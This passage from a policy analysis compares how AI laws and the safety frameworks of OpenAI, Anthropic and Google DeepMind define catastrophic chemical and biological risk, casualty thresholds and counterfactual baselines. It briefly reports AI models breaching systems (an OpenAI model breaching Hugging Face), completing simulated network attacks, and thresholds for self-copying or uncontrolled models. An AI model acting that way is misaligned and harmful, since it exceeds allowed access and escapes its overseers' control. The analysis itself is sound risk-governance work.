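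OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the European code. It covers risks that a model will contribute to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. That sentence omits the serious injuries in California's definition, so an employee who worked only from it would overlook an attack that killed ten people and injured 500. The omission may make little practical difference, though, since OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including" and states elsewhere in the document that it manages catastrophic risks as California defines them. OpenAI also warns that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and they do.

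Anthropic separates its policy from the law more explicitly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic" in the plain sense and does not follow any statute's definition. It gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Anthropic addresses SB 53's numbers in separate compliance documents.

This is hard to reconcile with the policy's threshold for known weapons, which covers chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Hardly any chemical weapon could destabilise global systems, so on a strict reading the threshold excludes nearly all chemical weapons, even though it names them. The threshold for novel weapons is clearer. In the July 2026 version, it covered weapons that could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

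Anthropic did use numbers in the federal bill it circulated in Congress in 2026. The bill set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, as Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* for the conservative magazine The New American. Both companies therefore use a low casualty number for lawmakers and a much higher threshold of harm for themselves.

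Google DeepMind's wording differs in kind. Anterola and colleagues quote its 2025 threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it adds enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale". The phrase contains no figure, but "expected harm" is a quantity that an analyst can calculate. In their own model, Anterola and colleagues estimate it for each type of attack as

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

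and then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI.

An expected-harm test and a single-incident test can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a model led to ten extra attacks a year, each seriously injuring 20 people. The expected harm would be 200 people a year, but SB 53 would not apply because each attack would fall well below its threshold of 50 people. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a single attack on 10,000 people would add an expected harm of only ten people, but SB 53 might well apply if a court found the risk material.

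| Text | People harmed | Do injuries count? | Single incident? | Chemical events covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | Probably, since "casualties" normally includes the injured | No | Creation or use of a weapon, undefined |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 | Yes, if serious | Yes | Creation or release of a weapon, undefined |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | 50 or more | Yes, if serious | Yes | Development or release of a weapon |
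| EU code of practice | No number | No rule | No | Attacks and accidents, with weapons or materials |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands | Yes, if grave | No | Creation and use of weapons |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 | Not mentioned | Yes | Attacks and accidents, with weapons or materials |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No general number; COVID-19 scale for novel weapons | No rule | No | Production and use of weapons |

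### Testing the definitions on real events

None of the following events involved AI. We assume that a model had given whatever help each law or policy requires, and ask whether the harm would have been large enough and of the right kind to qualify.

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, though other estimates are several times higher, and official counts of the injured exceed half a million. In March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died within about a year and a fourteenth died in 2020. Around 50 others were severely injured, nearly 1,000 had temporary vision problems, and about 5,500 went to hospital.

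In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus. The United States counted 1,429 dead and France at least 281, while Médecins Sans Frontières reported that three hospitals had treated about 3,600 patients, of whom 355 died. In April 2018, attackers used chlorine in Douma, in the same area. OPCW inspectors concluded in 2023 that the chlorine had killed 43 named people and affected dozens more.

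| Definition | Bhopal, 1984 | Tokyo, 1995 | Ghouta, 2013 | Douma, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Not under the weapons clause, because it was an accident | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| SB 53, RAISE and FRONTIER | Large enough, but no weapon | Yes, but narrowly if only severe injuries count | Yes | Probably, if enough of the injuries were serious |
| EU code of practice | In scope | In scope | In scope | In scope |
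| OpenAI, more than 50 fatalities | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, thousands dead or gravely injured | Large enough, but no weapon | No | Depends on whose count is right | No |
| Anthropic, plain meaning | Probably not | No | Probably not | No |

Whether the Tokyo attack reaches a threshold of 50 casualties depends on which injuries count. The deaths alone fall far below 50. Adding the severe injuries brings the total into the sixties, so a dispute over a dozen patients could decide the matter. Adding the people with temporary eye trouble brings it above 1,000. This is the best-known chemical attack by a non-state group and the kind of event that OpenAI's High threshold is about, yet it does not amount to severe harm as OpenAI defines the term.

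Bhopal had by far the most victims, and it falls outside the weapons clauses of the American texts because nobody has established that anyone meant to release the gas, although Union Carbide blamed a saboteur. This follows the Convention's general purpose criterion, but it leaves a gap if a model helps to cause an industrial disaster. Another clause in SB 1047 might have filled the gap. It covered a model that acted with limited oversight and did something that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. SB 53 narrows the list of crimes to murder, assault, extortion and theft. A model that carelessly caused a disaster while running a chemical plant would probably fall outside SB 53, unless it had also escaped its user's control.

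The single-incident rule also matters for the Tokyo attack. The cult released sarin on five trains on three subway lines within a few minutes. Most people would call that one incident, though a defence lawyer could argue that it was five. Nine months earlier, the same group had used sarin in Matsumoto, where eight people eventually died. The earlier draft of SB 53, which included the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", would have let a regulator combine the two attacks. The enacted version requires each attack to meet the threshold on its own. The difference would be larger still for Syria, where there were many separate chlorine attacks over several years. OPCW inspectors found that one of these, in Saraqib two months before the Douma attack, had injured 12 people, too few to meet any of the thresholds above.

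Douma is the hardest case for a threshold based only on deaths. The attack used an ordinary industrial chemical and caused an international crisis, but it killed 43 people, eight fewer than the 51 mentioned in OpenAI's compliance document.

### Fifty or thousands

The best reason for a low threshold is that nobody can predict how many people an attack will harm. Chlorine injured 12 people in Saraqib and killed 43 in Douma. A developer assessing a model before release has to judge what someone might do with it, but no test of the model's chemistry could predict which of those two outcomes would occur. A threshold in the thousands requires such a forecast, whereas a threshold of 50 only requires the developer to accept that an attack could be severe, which is easier to defend.

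A low number also fits what the public expects. No government would have considered the attack on Tokyo's commuters too small to matter. Smaller attacks are probably more likely than huge ones, so a company that plans only for thousands of victims may be preparing for the rarer event. The duties that come with California's number are also modest. A large developer has to publish its approach, assess the risk and report incidents, and these duties don't prevent a water engineer from getting an answer about chlorine.

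SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties leaves most toxic industrial chemicals within the law. In January 2005, a freight train carrying chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, crashed in Graniteville, South Carolina. Nine people died from the gas and hospitals admitted 75 others, according to federal investigators. Many other industrial chemicals could also cause more than 50 casualties in the quantities that companies ship. SB 53 therefore has to rely on other provisions to narrow its scope, mainly the requirement of expert-level assistance and an exclusion for information that is publicly accessible elsewhere.

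Advocates of a high casualty threshold can point out that a company has limited specialists, testing time and public patience. If it treats an event with 60 injured and one with a million dead as the same kind of catastrophe, it may devote too much of these to the first. OpenAI makes this argument about proportion, and it is reasonable for deciding when to halt a model's development, which the *Preparedness Framework* requires at the Critical level until adequate safeguards exist. Few people would want a company to stop all work on a model over a risk the size of the Graniteville crash.

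But a high casualty threshold mostly excludes chemical weapons, even if the policy names them. Of the four events, only Bhopal clearly reached thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and it was an accident. Ghouta may have reached that level, but it was a military rocket attack, far beyond the abilities of the novice whom most thresholds describe. No chemical event in history comes close to the scale of COVID-19, so a threshold set at that scale applies in practice to pandemics. A company may have good reasons to rank pathogens above chemicals, but it should say so directly, as OpenAI does in a footnote, because a reader who sees "chemical and biological" in a threshold will assume that it covers both.

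Low and high casualty thresholds are easier to reconcile if they trigger different duties. A low threshold makes sense for disclosure and incident reports, which cost little even if the feared attack turns out to be small, while a high one makes sense for stopping a model's development or release, since doing so by mistake is expensive. OpenAI's two documents already come close to this arrangement. SB 1047 shows the risk of doing otherwise, because it tied a ban on release to an undefined phrase. Deciding whether a chatbot should answer a single question requires some other basis, because the question could involve any amount of chlorine, or none, and the developer has no casualty figure to compare with 50 or 5,000.

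## Who is helped and how much: the wording of company thresholds

A casualty figure sets the size of the disaster a company is worried about. To define when a model could contribute to one, companies describe the help it would give, usually in a single sentence that covers who receives the help, how much it adds and what they could make with it. Since 2025 developers have had to apply these sentences to real models, and much has depended on how they interpreted words such as "significantly" and "obtain".

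### Three companies' wording

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table below follows their comparison for OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. The Anthropic entries come from the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July.

| Threshold | Who receives help | How much help | What they could do with it |
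|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" | Create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team | The model stands in for a world-leading specialist | Design and deploy a new weapon that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 |
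| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to succeed | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | The model enables the expert, or does the engineering or synthesis itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | "Uplift" that results in additional expected harm | Cause harm "at severe scale" in certain reference scenarios |

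Anterola and colleagues find that the lower thresholds of all three companies mean roughly the same thing, which should make a common standard easier to write. They warn that the agreement is only in the written definitions. Their study was about biological risk, so they did not examine the wording about chemicals. The upper thresholds differ more. Google DeepMind publishes no equivalent to CB-2 or Critical, and OpenAI had not yet published evaluations that put Critical into practice.

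The people described in the lower thresholds are not complete beginners. Anthropic's example is someone with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and Anterola and colleagues read OpenAI's "novice" as having some technical expertise too. Google DeepMind describes its actors by their resources, which Anterola and colleagues take to imply a similar level of skill. But resources don't necessarily indicate skill, especially with ordinary chemicals. A waterworks operator with no degree or budget may know far more about chlorine than a software engineer whose degree fits Anthropic's description.

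The thresholds differ more in their verbs than in the users they describe. Suppose a model's advice cuts the time a graduate needs to finish a dangerous project from a year to six months. Most people would call that significant help, so it would count towards CB-1. It would not obviously count towards High, because the model did not enable the graduate to do anything new. Under Google DeepMind's wording, it would count only if the time saved led to more expected harm.

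OpenAI also doesn't specify how many novices have to succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, objects that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Under the second reading, a model could help nearly every novice succeed and still fall below the threshold. The post still describes this kind of misuse as fairly low-stakes for models that run on a company's own servers, because the company would probably notice small cases first and could withdraw the model.

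None of these sentences names a test. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance but stopped in October 2024. It said that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The company now sets the criteria in each model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic had experts grade the model's help from 0 to 4. It treated a median grade of 2 as a meaningful signal of CB-1. For CB-2, it looked for a grade of 4 from at least a third of the experts. These cutoffs are clear, but Anthropic can change them with each new model.

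### What chlorine does to the wording

OpenAI's High threshold fits a nerve agent better than it fits chlorine, but it can be read to cover both. The word "create" suggests a danger that does not exist until someone makes it, and chlorine is already on sale. However, the threshold refers to "threats" rather than "weapons", and emergency planners would call chlorine a known chemical threat. A person arguably creates a threat just by planning to misuse an existing chemical, much as a change of purpose turns a product into a weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

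CB-1 is broader. It covers help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, so it plainly includes substances that need no synthesis. "Non-novel" appears only in the heading, and nothing limits the weapons to scheduled chemicals. The only restriction on the weapon is that it must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic's September 2026 summary of CB-1 mentions only synthesising a weapon, so it is narrower than the policy.

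Once a threshold covers help with obtaining and deploying a weapon, it is hard to say what doesn't count as help. A safety data sheet tells workers how poisonous a chemical is and what precautions to take, and someone with bad intentions could learn from it too. On a literal reading, a model that clearly explains the sheet has helped that person. Any chatbot that knows basic chemistry would then be part of the way to the threshold, which cannot be what Anthropic intends.

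The qualifying words have to exclude such cases. OpenAI's "counterfactual" does this best because it compares the model with the tools people had in 2021, when safety sheets were already online. Google DeepMind's "additional" works similarly. CB-1 has only "significantly", and the policy gives no baseline for judging it.

Anthropic specifies the comparison in the Mythos Preview system card, where it measures a model's help against the tools available in 2023. Its experts give a zero to an answer no better than a textbook or a simple web search. Anthropic also says it mainly studies whether a model can assist someone through long, difficult projects, rather than single answers. On that reading, providing a safety sheet does not count as help, and the threshold is much more reasonable than its wording suggests.

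The card also gives a rough scale for "catastrophic". For chemical scenarios, Anthropic asked its experts to consider events with more than 3,000 casualties, worse than the worst known terrorist attacks. This is closer to OpenAI's "thousands" than to the 50 in California's law. But "casualties" is as ambiguous here as in the statutes, and the Tokyo subway attack would exceed 3,000 if everyone who went to hospital counted.

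Anthropic blocked an even narrower range of content. In April its chemistry classifiers blocked only "high-priority non-dual-use chemical weapons content", although it monitored for chemical risks more generally. Chlorine is dual-use, so a worrying conversation about it could fall within the wording of CB-1 without being blocked.

That was a sensible way to spare water engineers, but nobody could have worked it out from the threshold, and the practice soon changed. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then relaxed those safeguards in August but kept blocking dual-use toxicology. The wording of CB-1 was the same in July as in February. To know which questions a Claude model would answer, a toxicologist had to follow the announcements for each release.

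### From "significantly help" to scarce specialists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, used the phrase "significantly help" in both thresholds. A model reached CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and CB-2 if it could do the same for threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Within six weeks, Anthropic was publicly having trouble with both thresholds.

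In the Mythos Preview system card, published on 7 April, Anthropic wrote that "it is hard to be confident" about whether a model passes CB-1. It had found that Mythos Preview could probably give specific, actionable information and save even experts substantial time. Anthropic did not say whether that was enough to pass CB-1, but applied the safeguards anyway.

CB-2's wording had the opposite problem, because it was too easy to satisfy. Anthropic acknowledged that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already gave threat actors significant help by making them more productive in general. A good spreadsheet would also make a weapons team more productive, so a threshold that counts general productivity gains is too broad. Anterola and colleagues found a similar admission in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published the same month.

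Anthropic meant a much larger change, like the one a team would get from continuous access to a world-leading expert. Mythos Preview fell short of that standard because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling good ideas from bad ones. Anthropic argued that CB-2 would be meaningless if it meant the same as CB-1, and said it would probably revise the policy.

The revision came on 26 May, in version 3.3. Anthropic (2026) described its aim as "to better track the threat model of concern".

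| Part of CB-2 | February 2026 | After the May 2026 rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| User | Threat actors, for example expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
| Help | "Significantly help" | Replace scarce expertise that the team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists |
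| Harm | Damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| Baseline | None | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The new version is much easier to apply. An evaluator can ask whether a team with a model performs as well as a team with a top specialist, which is difficult to answer but well defined. The new version also requires far more help from the model than before, but less severe harm, so a weapon as bad as COVID-19 now qualifies when previously it did not.

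Anthropic noted in a footnote to the April card that its approach resembled an older version of the policy, which had described raising a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to roughly the level of a state-backed bioweapons programme. In hindsight, the February wording looks like a failed attempt at simplification.

The rewritten CB-2 no longer covers industrial chemicals, because nobody needs a rare specialist to design a substance that factories already produce. Only CB-1 is left to cover them, and Anthropic did not rewrite it. In July, CB-1 still used the verb that had proved unworkable in CB-2 in April, and it specified no baseline.

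### Acting without proof

Vague wording matters more because tests mostly can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. When it introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies end.

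When unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted as if it had. Anthropic's stricter safeguards, in place since May 2025, include classifiers, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, and protection against theft of the model. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in 2025, as it had ChatGPT agent, while stating that it lacked definitive evidence. It reasoned similarly about cyberattacks in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in an upcoming model. Google DeepMind took precautions over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but later assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below its CBRN threshold in November 2025.

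This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to call a model safe. Anthropic added it to its policy in October 2024 by requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. The approach makes sense for weapons that could kill many people, because an unneeded safeguard can be removed later, but it may be impossible to undo a mistaken release. Anthropic found the safeguards affordable, at least at this level.

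Precaution is a weak argument for persuading outsiders, however. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act too, but it admits that its own uncertainty weakened its case. A company that can say only that it cannot rule out a danger gives sceptical governments little reason to legislate, and gives users little idea of what would make it lift a restriction. If quick tests can't show that a model is dangerous and slow ones finish too late, a safeguard adopted because of uncertainty may remain until that uncertainty is resolved.

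A company may also fail to apply a safeguard everywhere it intended to. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that chats by outside contractors who rated its models had run without the biological classifiers for almost a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious item in the company's *Risk Report*. About 50,000 contractors took part, and the classifiers missed their chats because the traffic was labeled for internal use. The gap began in May 2025, the month the stricter safeguards took effect. Better wording of Anthropic's threshold would not have prevented it.

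### Do companies rewrite thresholds once models cross them?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the major AI releases, predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He would rather companies honour a threshold even when they think a case should not count, because a commitment is meant to bind a company that would prefer to make an exception.

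The record partly supports him. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a "checkpoint", saying that the abilities it had first described did not call for stronger safeguards. In 2026 it rewrote CB-2 and revised its threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and July.

Whether a company's policy sets a threshold for cyberattacks can matter in practice. Older versions of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues compare what happened next at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyberattacks in April 2026 and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated corporate network, completing the whole attack in six of ten runs, compared with two for GPT-5.5, but this result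 triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic did hold the model back from general release.

OpenAI also changed its rules in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but could now consider releasing one that presented a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. Safety experts were divided over the changes.

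Three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. Although the timing looks suspicious, it isn't clear that the old promise would have blocked the release, because that promise was about the risk a model presented and the new rating is about what a model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it did so after finding that an upcoming model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and after another of its models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

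The companies' best reply is that they wrote the early thresholds before they knew what dangerous help would look like, and sometimes described the wrong thing. This is convincing for CB-2, because many ordinary models already met that threshold, so it could not be used to identify the dangerous ones. Applying it literally would have put extra restrictions on models across the industry because they made people more productive. Mowshowitz accepts part of this argument, since companies that can never loosen a rule will be afraid to write strict ones.

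Other details count against the idea that Anthropic was simply avoiding a result it disliked. It published the awkward reading of CB-2 itself, seven weeks before changing the text. It kept CB-1, the threshold whose safeguards were already in force, and lowered the level of harm in CB-2. Under the policy, crossing CB-2 would have required Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more uses and share its findings with policymakers, but not to stop work. Anthropic recommends much stronger defences against well-resourced attackers for the whole industry, but does not promise to adopt them alone.

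But the rewrite did make one later decision easier. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Anthropic acknowledged that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. Under the February wording, it would have been hard to argue that such a model had not crossed the threshold, unless Anthropic relied on the requirement of damage far beyond COVID-19. Under the May wording, Anthropic could conclude that the model still did not replace a top specialist, though with less confidence than before.

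Mowshowitz also worries that the new version covers only one route to a novel weapon. The rewritten CB-2 barely addresses a team that already employs a specialist and might work several times faster with a model. He thinks Anthropic moved some goalposts over Mythos 5 but took the danger seriously enough to impose severe restrictions on biology. To him, both Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions look good so far.

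The better complaint is that a company can reword a threshold after seeing how its model did under it. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The company publishes every version with a list of changes, but outsiders can't block them. In May the people approving the new CB-2 already knew how the latest model had done under the old one. A company in that position could judge its next model under both wordings and publish both results, which would show whether the new wording changed the outcome.

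## Compared with what: measuring the harm a model adds

OpenAI's High threshold counts only "counterfactual" help, and Google DeepMind's threshold counts only "additional" harm, so both companies have to compare their models with something else. Any model with basic chemistry knowledge can give dangerous answers. But armies used chlorine as a weapon decades before chatbots existed, so a dangerous answer doesn't by itself show that releasing the model made anyone less safe.

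OpenAI makes the same comparison when it decides which dangers to track. One of its criteria is that a harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost with the tools available in about 2021. A poisoning that a disgruntled employee could have carried out without a chatbot is not net new, even if the employee consulted one.

People who doubt the danger also favour the comparison. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical paper, urged policymakers to establish precisely how models increase the risk of physical harm, and to test this with clear controls, instead of requiring assessments without a sound theoretical basis.

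### Expected harm with and without the model

Anterola and colleagues use an expected-harm formula to compare a world with the model to a world without it. For each way of causing harm, which they call a pathway, an analyst multiplies the attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success in each world. The result with the model minus the result without it is the harm the model adds through that pathway, and the analyst sums these differences across all pathways. A model can add harm by drawing in more attackers, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making successful attacks more harmful.

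The numbers in this example are invented, and the two pathways do not represent any particular weapon.

| | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 10 |
| Casualties per success | 20 | 500 |
| Chance of success without the model | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 11% | 1% |
| Expected casualties per year without the model | 20 | 5 |
| Expected casualties per year with the model | 22 | 50 |
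| Casualties the model adds | 2 | 45 |

Without AI, pathway A causes four times as much harm as pathway B, so a hospital or police force should prepare for A first. An AI developer should worry more about B, because its model adds 45 casualties a year through B and only two through A. A developer who ranked dangers by the harm they already cause would wrongly put its strongest safeguards on A.

The result also depends on how a tester reports the change. The chance of success rises by one percentage point in pathway A and 0.9 in pathway B, but in relative terms it rises by a tenth in A and tenfold in B. Neither the absolute nor the relative change is enough on its own to rank the pathways. Nearly all of the gap between 2 and 45 comes from the difference in casualties per success, which a test of the model's abilities does not measure.

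"Expected" here means a long-run average. In pathway B with the model, an attack would succeed about once every ten years, so most years would have no casualties. A company could therefore see no casualties from its model for several years and still have been wrong about the risk.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used this kind of model to estimate how likely a lone attacker or very small group is to start an epidemic. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, Righetti estimated, the number of people able to engineer a virus would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000, and some groups would also become more likely to try. Without new safeguards, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates of 2,000 deaths a year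 without AI and 8,000 with it, which means they expected AI to add half as many deaths as Righetti did.

The uncertainty is much larger than that disagreement. Righetti's 90% range for the world with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, so its lower end is below the central estimate for the world without AI. A calculation like this is much more useful for finding out which assumptions people disagree about than for deciding whether a model has crossed a numerical threshold.

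The formula also leaves out harm that a model prevents. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cyberattack estimates don't count the help that models give defenders. This omission could matter a good deal for ordinary chemicals. If a chatbot tells a parent to leave the room after mixing two cleaning products, a count of attacks doesn't include that benefit.

### Why one hard step matters

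The chance of success in the formula usually combines the chances of several steps. When every step must succeed, the analyst multiplies these chances. If a project has three steps with chances of 50%, 80% and 1%, the overall chance is 0.4%. A model that made the first step certain would raise this to 0.8%, and one that also made the second step certain would raise it to 1%. Help with those two steps could not raise it further, because a project cannot be more likely to succeed than its hardest step.

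This is a good reason to doubt that a well-informed chatbot changes much. Anterola and colleagues apply the argument to biology, where models have improved most at the early steps that depend on reading, while later steps depend on physical materials and hands-on skill.

The hard step limits the overall chance of success, but a small chance can still double or grow tenfold. In pathway B the chance of success never exceeds 1%, yet the model still adds 45 casualties a year. The hard step is therefore most reassuring when a success would cause limited harm.

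The hard-step argument is also less reassuring if an attacker has more than one way past the hard step. With three independent routes, each with a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99), or about 3%. The overall chance in the example would triple, from 0.4% to about 1.2%. Anterola and colleagues warn that an analyst who treats such a step as a single obstacle will underestimate the risk. They leave open how many routes exist, which may depend on the attacker's abilities. They also expect automated laboratories and AI design tools to weaken some of the physical barriers, so they treat the hard-step argument as an assumption that must be rechecked over time.

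Manufacturers already make industrial chemicals, so the remaining barriers to misuse include guarded sites, screened staff and suppliers who check their customers. A chatbot's knowledge of toxicology does little to weaken any of these, which should keep the model's contribution small. But this estimate depends on the barriers staying in place, and the United States stopped enforcing its main programme for securing chemical plants in 2023. An AI developer could reasonably assume one year that a substance is hard to get and be wrong the next, even if its model has not changed.

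### Choosing the baseline

The model adds 45 casualties in pathway B only if an attempt would otherwise have a 0.1% chance of success. Suppose other AI tools have already raised the chance to 0.9%. Expected harm without the new model is then 10 × 0.9% × 500, or 45 casualties a year, and the new model adds five.

The next table adds an invented chance of 0.3% for the AI tools of 2023. The new model is the same in every row.

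| Baseline for pathway B | Chance of success without the new model | Expected casualties without it | Casualties it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 0.1% | 5 | 45 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 0.3% | 15 | 35 |
| Everything available now, including rival models | 0.9% | 45 | 5 |

OpenAI uses the 2021 baseline in its High threshold and kept it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. An ability that an early chatbot already had can count towards OpenAI's threshold but would not count under Anthropic's example. For industrial chemicals, the choice of date probably makes little difference, since information about their hazards was on the internet well before 2021.

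Comparing each model with a fixed date keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a company instead compares each model with the one before it and acts only if the new model adds at least 20 expected casualties a year. Over four releases, the chance of success in pathway B rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.7% and 0.9%. Each release adds ten expected casualties a year, so the company never acts, although the total has grown from five to 45. If it had compared each model with 2021, it would have acted at the second release, when the increase reached 20.

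However, the 2021 baseline becomes harder to reconstruct every year. Search engines now include AI answers, so experts have to rely on memory to judge what a novice could have done without them. The 2021 baseline also overstates what a company can achieve by withholding a model. If the other tools remain available, withholding the new one prevents five casualties a year, not the 45 that the 2021 baseline implies. The 2021 baseline is therefore better for deciding whether models of a certain ability need safeguards, and the current baseline is better for estimating the effect of a single company's decision.

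Nobody can look up any of these baselines. Analysts of cyberattacks can check their estimates against breach reports and correct them. Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that analysts have no comparable record, so even careful estimates remain expert guesses. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) add that much laboratory skill is unwritten, which makes it hard to establish what people can do without AI. The record for chemicals is somewhat better. Attacks and industrial accidents give an idea of how many people a release can hurt, but little idea of how many people have tried to cause one and failed.

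### When competitors set the baseline

If the baseline includes rival models, it can leave no company responsible for the added harm. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and either one alone would raise the chance of success in pathway B from 0.1% to 1%. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing because the other is available anyway, even though together the two models have added 45 casualties a year.

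Companies call this kind of comparison marginal risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It may do so only if

- the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- it acknowledges the change publicly;
- its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's, and it shares information to support that claim.

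These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but its least careful competitor still determines how far it may go. The first condition is also easier to meet after a competitor has raised the risk, for the same reason that the new model in the table adds only five casualties.

Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The current policy lets Anthropic argue that its models pose little risk compared with the risk other companies' models unavoidably pose. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on that argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the accompanying Risk Report, which otherwise needs approval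 only from the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. When the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors' models and explain what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

More usefully, Anthropic has to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, even if its own share is small. The policy does not require numbers, but in the example, readers should learn both that expected harm has reached 50 casualties a year and that the newest model accounts for only five of them.

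How much a rival model raises the baseline depends on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from a model by a factor that depends on how its developer releases it. The factor is one for ordinary public access, lower for vetted customers, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards. They chose these values without measurements. The distinction still matters for marginal risk because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies, which stay in everyone's baseline.

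### What the law treats as public

American lawmakers set a baseline differently, by excluding information that people can already find. The vetoed SB 1047 did not count harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. Supporters sometimes described this as an exemption for all public information. *My takes on SB 1047*, a forum post, objected that a developer could still be liable for public information that an ordinary person could not reasonably have obtained. An article in a specialist journal might have been such a case.

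According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the act does not count a risk from information that the public can also find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Foundation models are a broad category that includes general-purpose chatbots. The act does not use an ordinary person as its standard, so a journal article would probably count as public even if few people could understand it.

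SB 1047 and SB 53 also differ on whether another AI model can count as a public source. SB 1047 ruled out only "covered" models, mostly those that cost more than $100 million to train, and their derivatives. A free chatbot from a small company could therefore have counted as a public source, and each new one would have raised the baseline for the largest developers. SB 53 rules out every foundation model, whatever its size, so developers cannot claim this exclusion by pointing to each other's chatbots.

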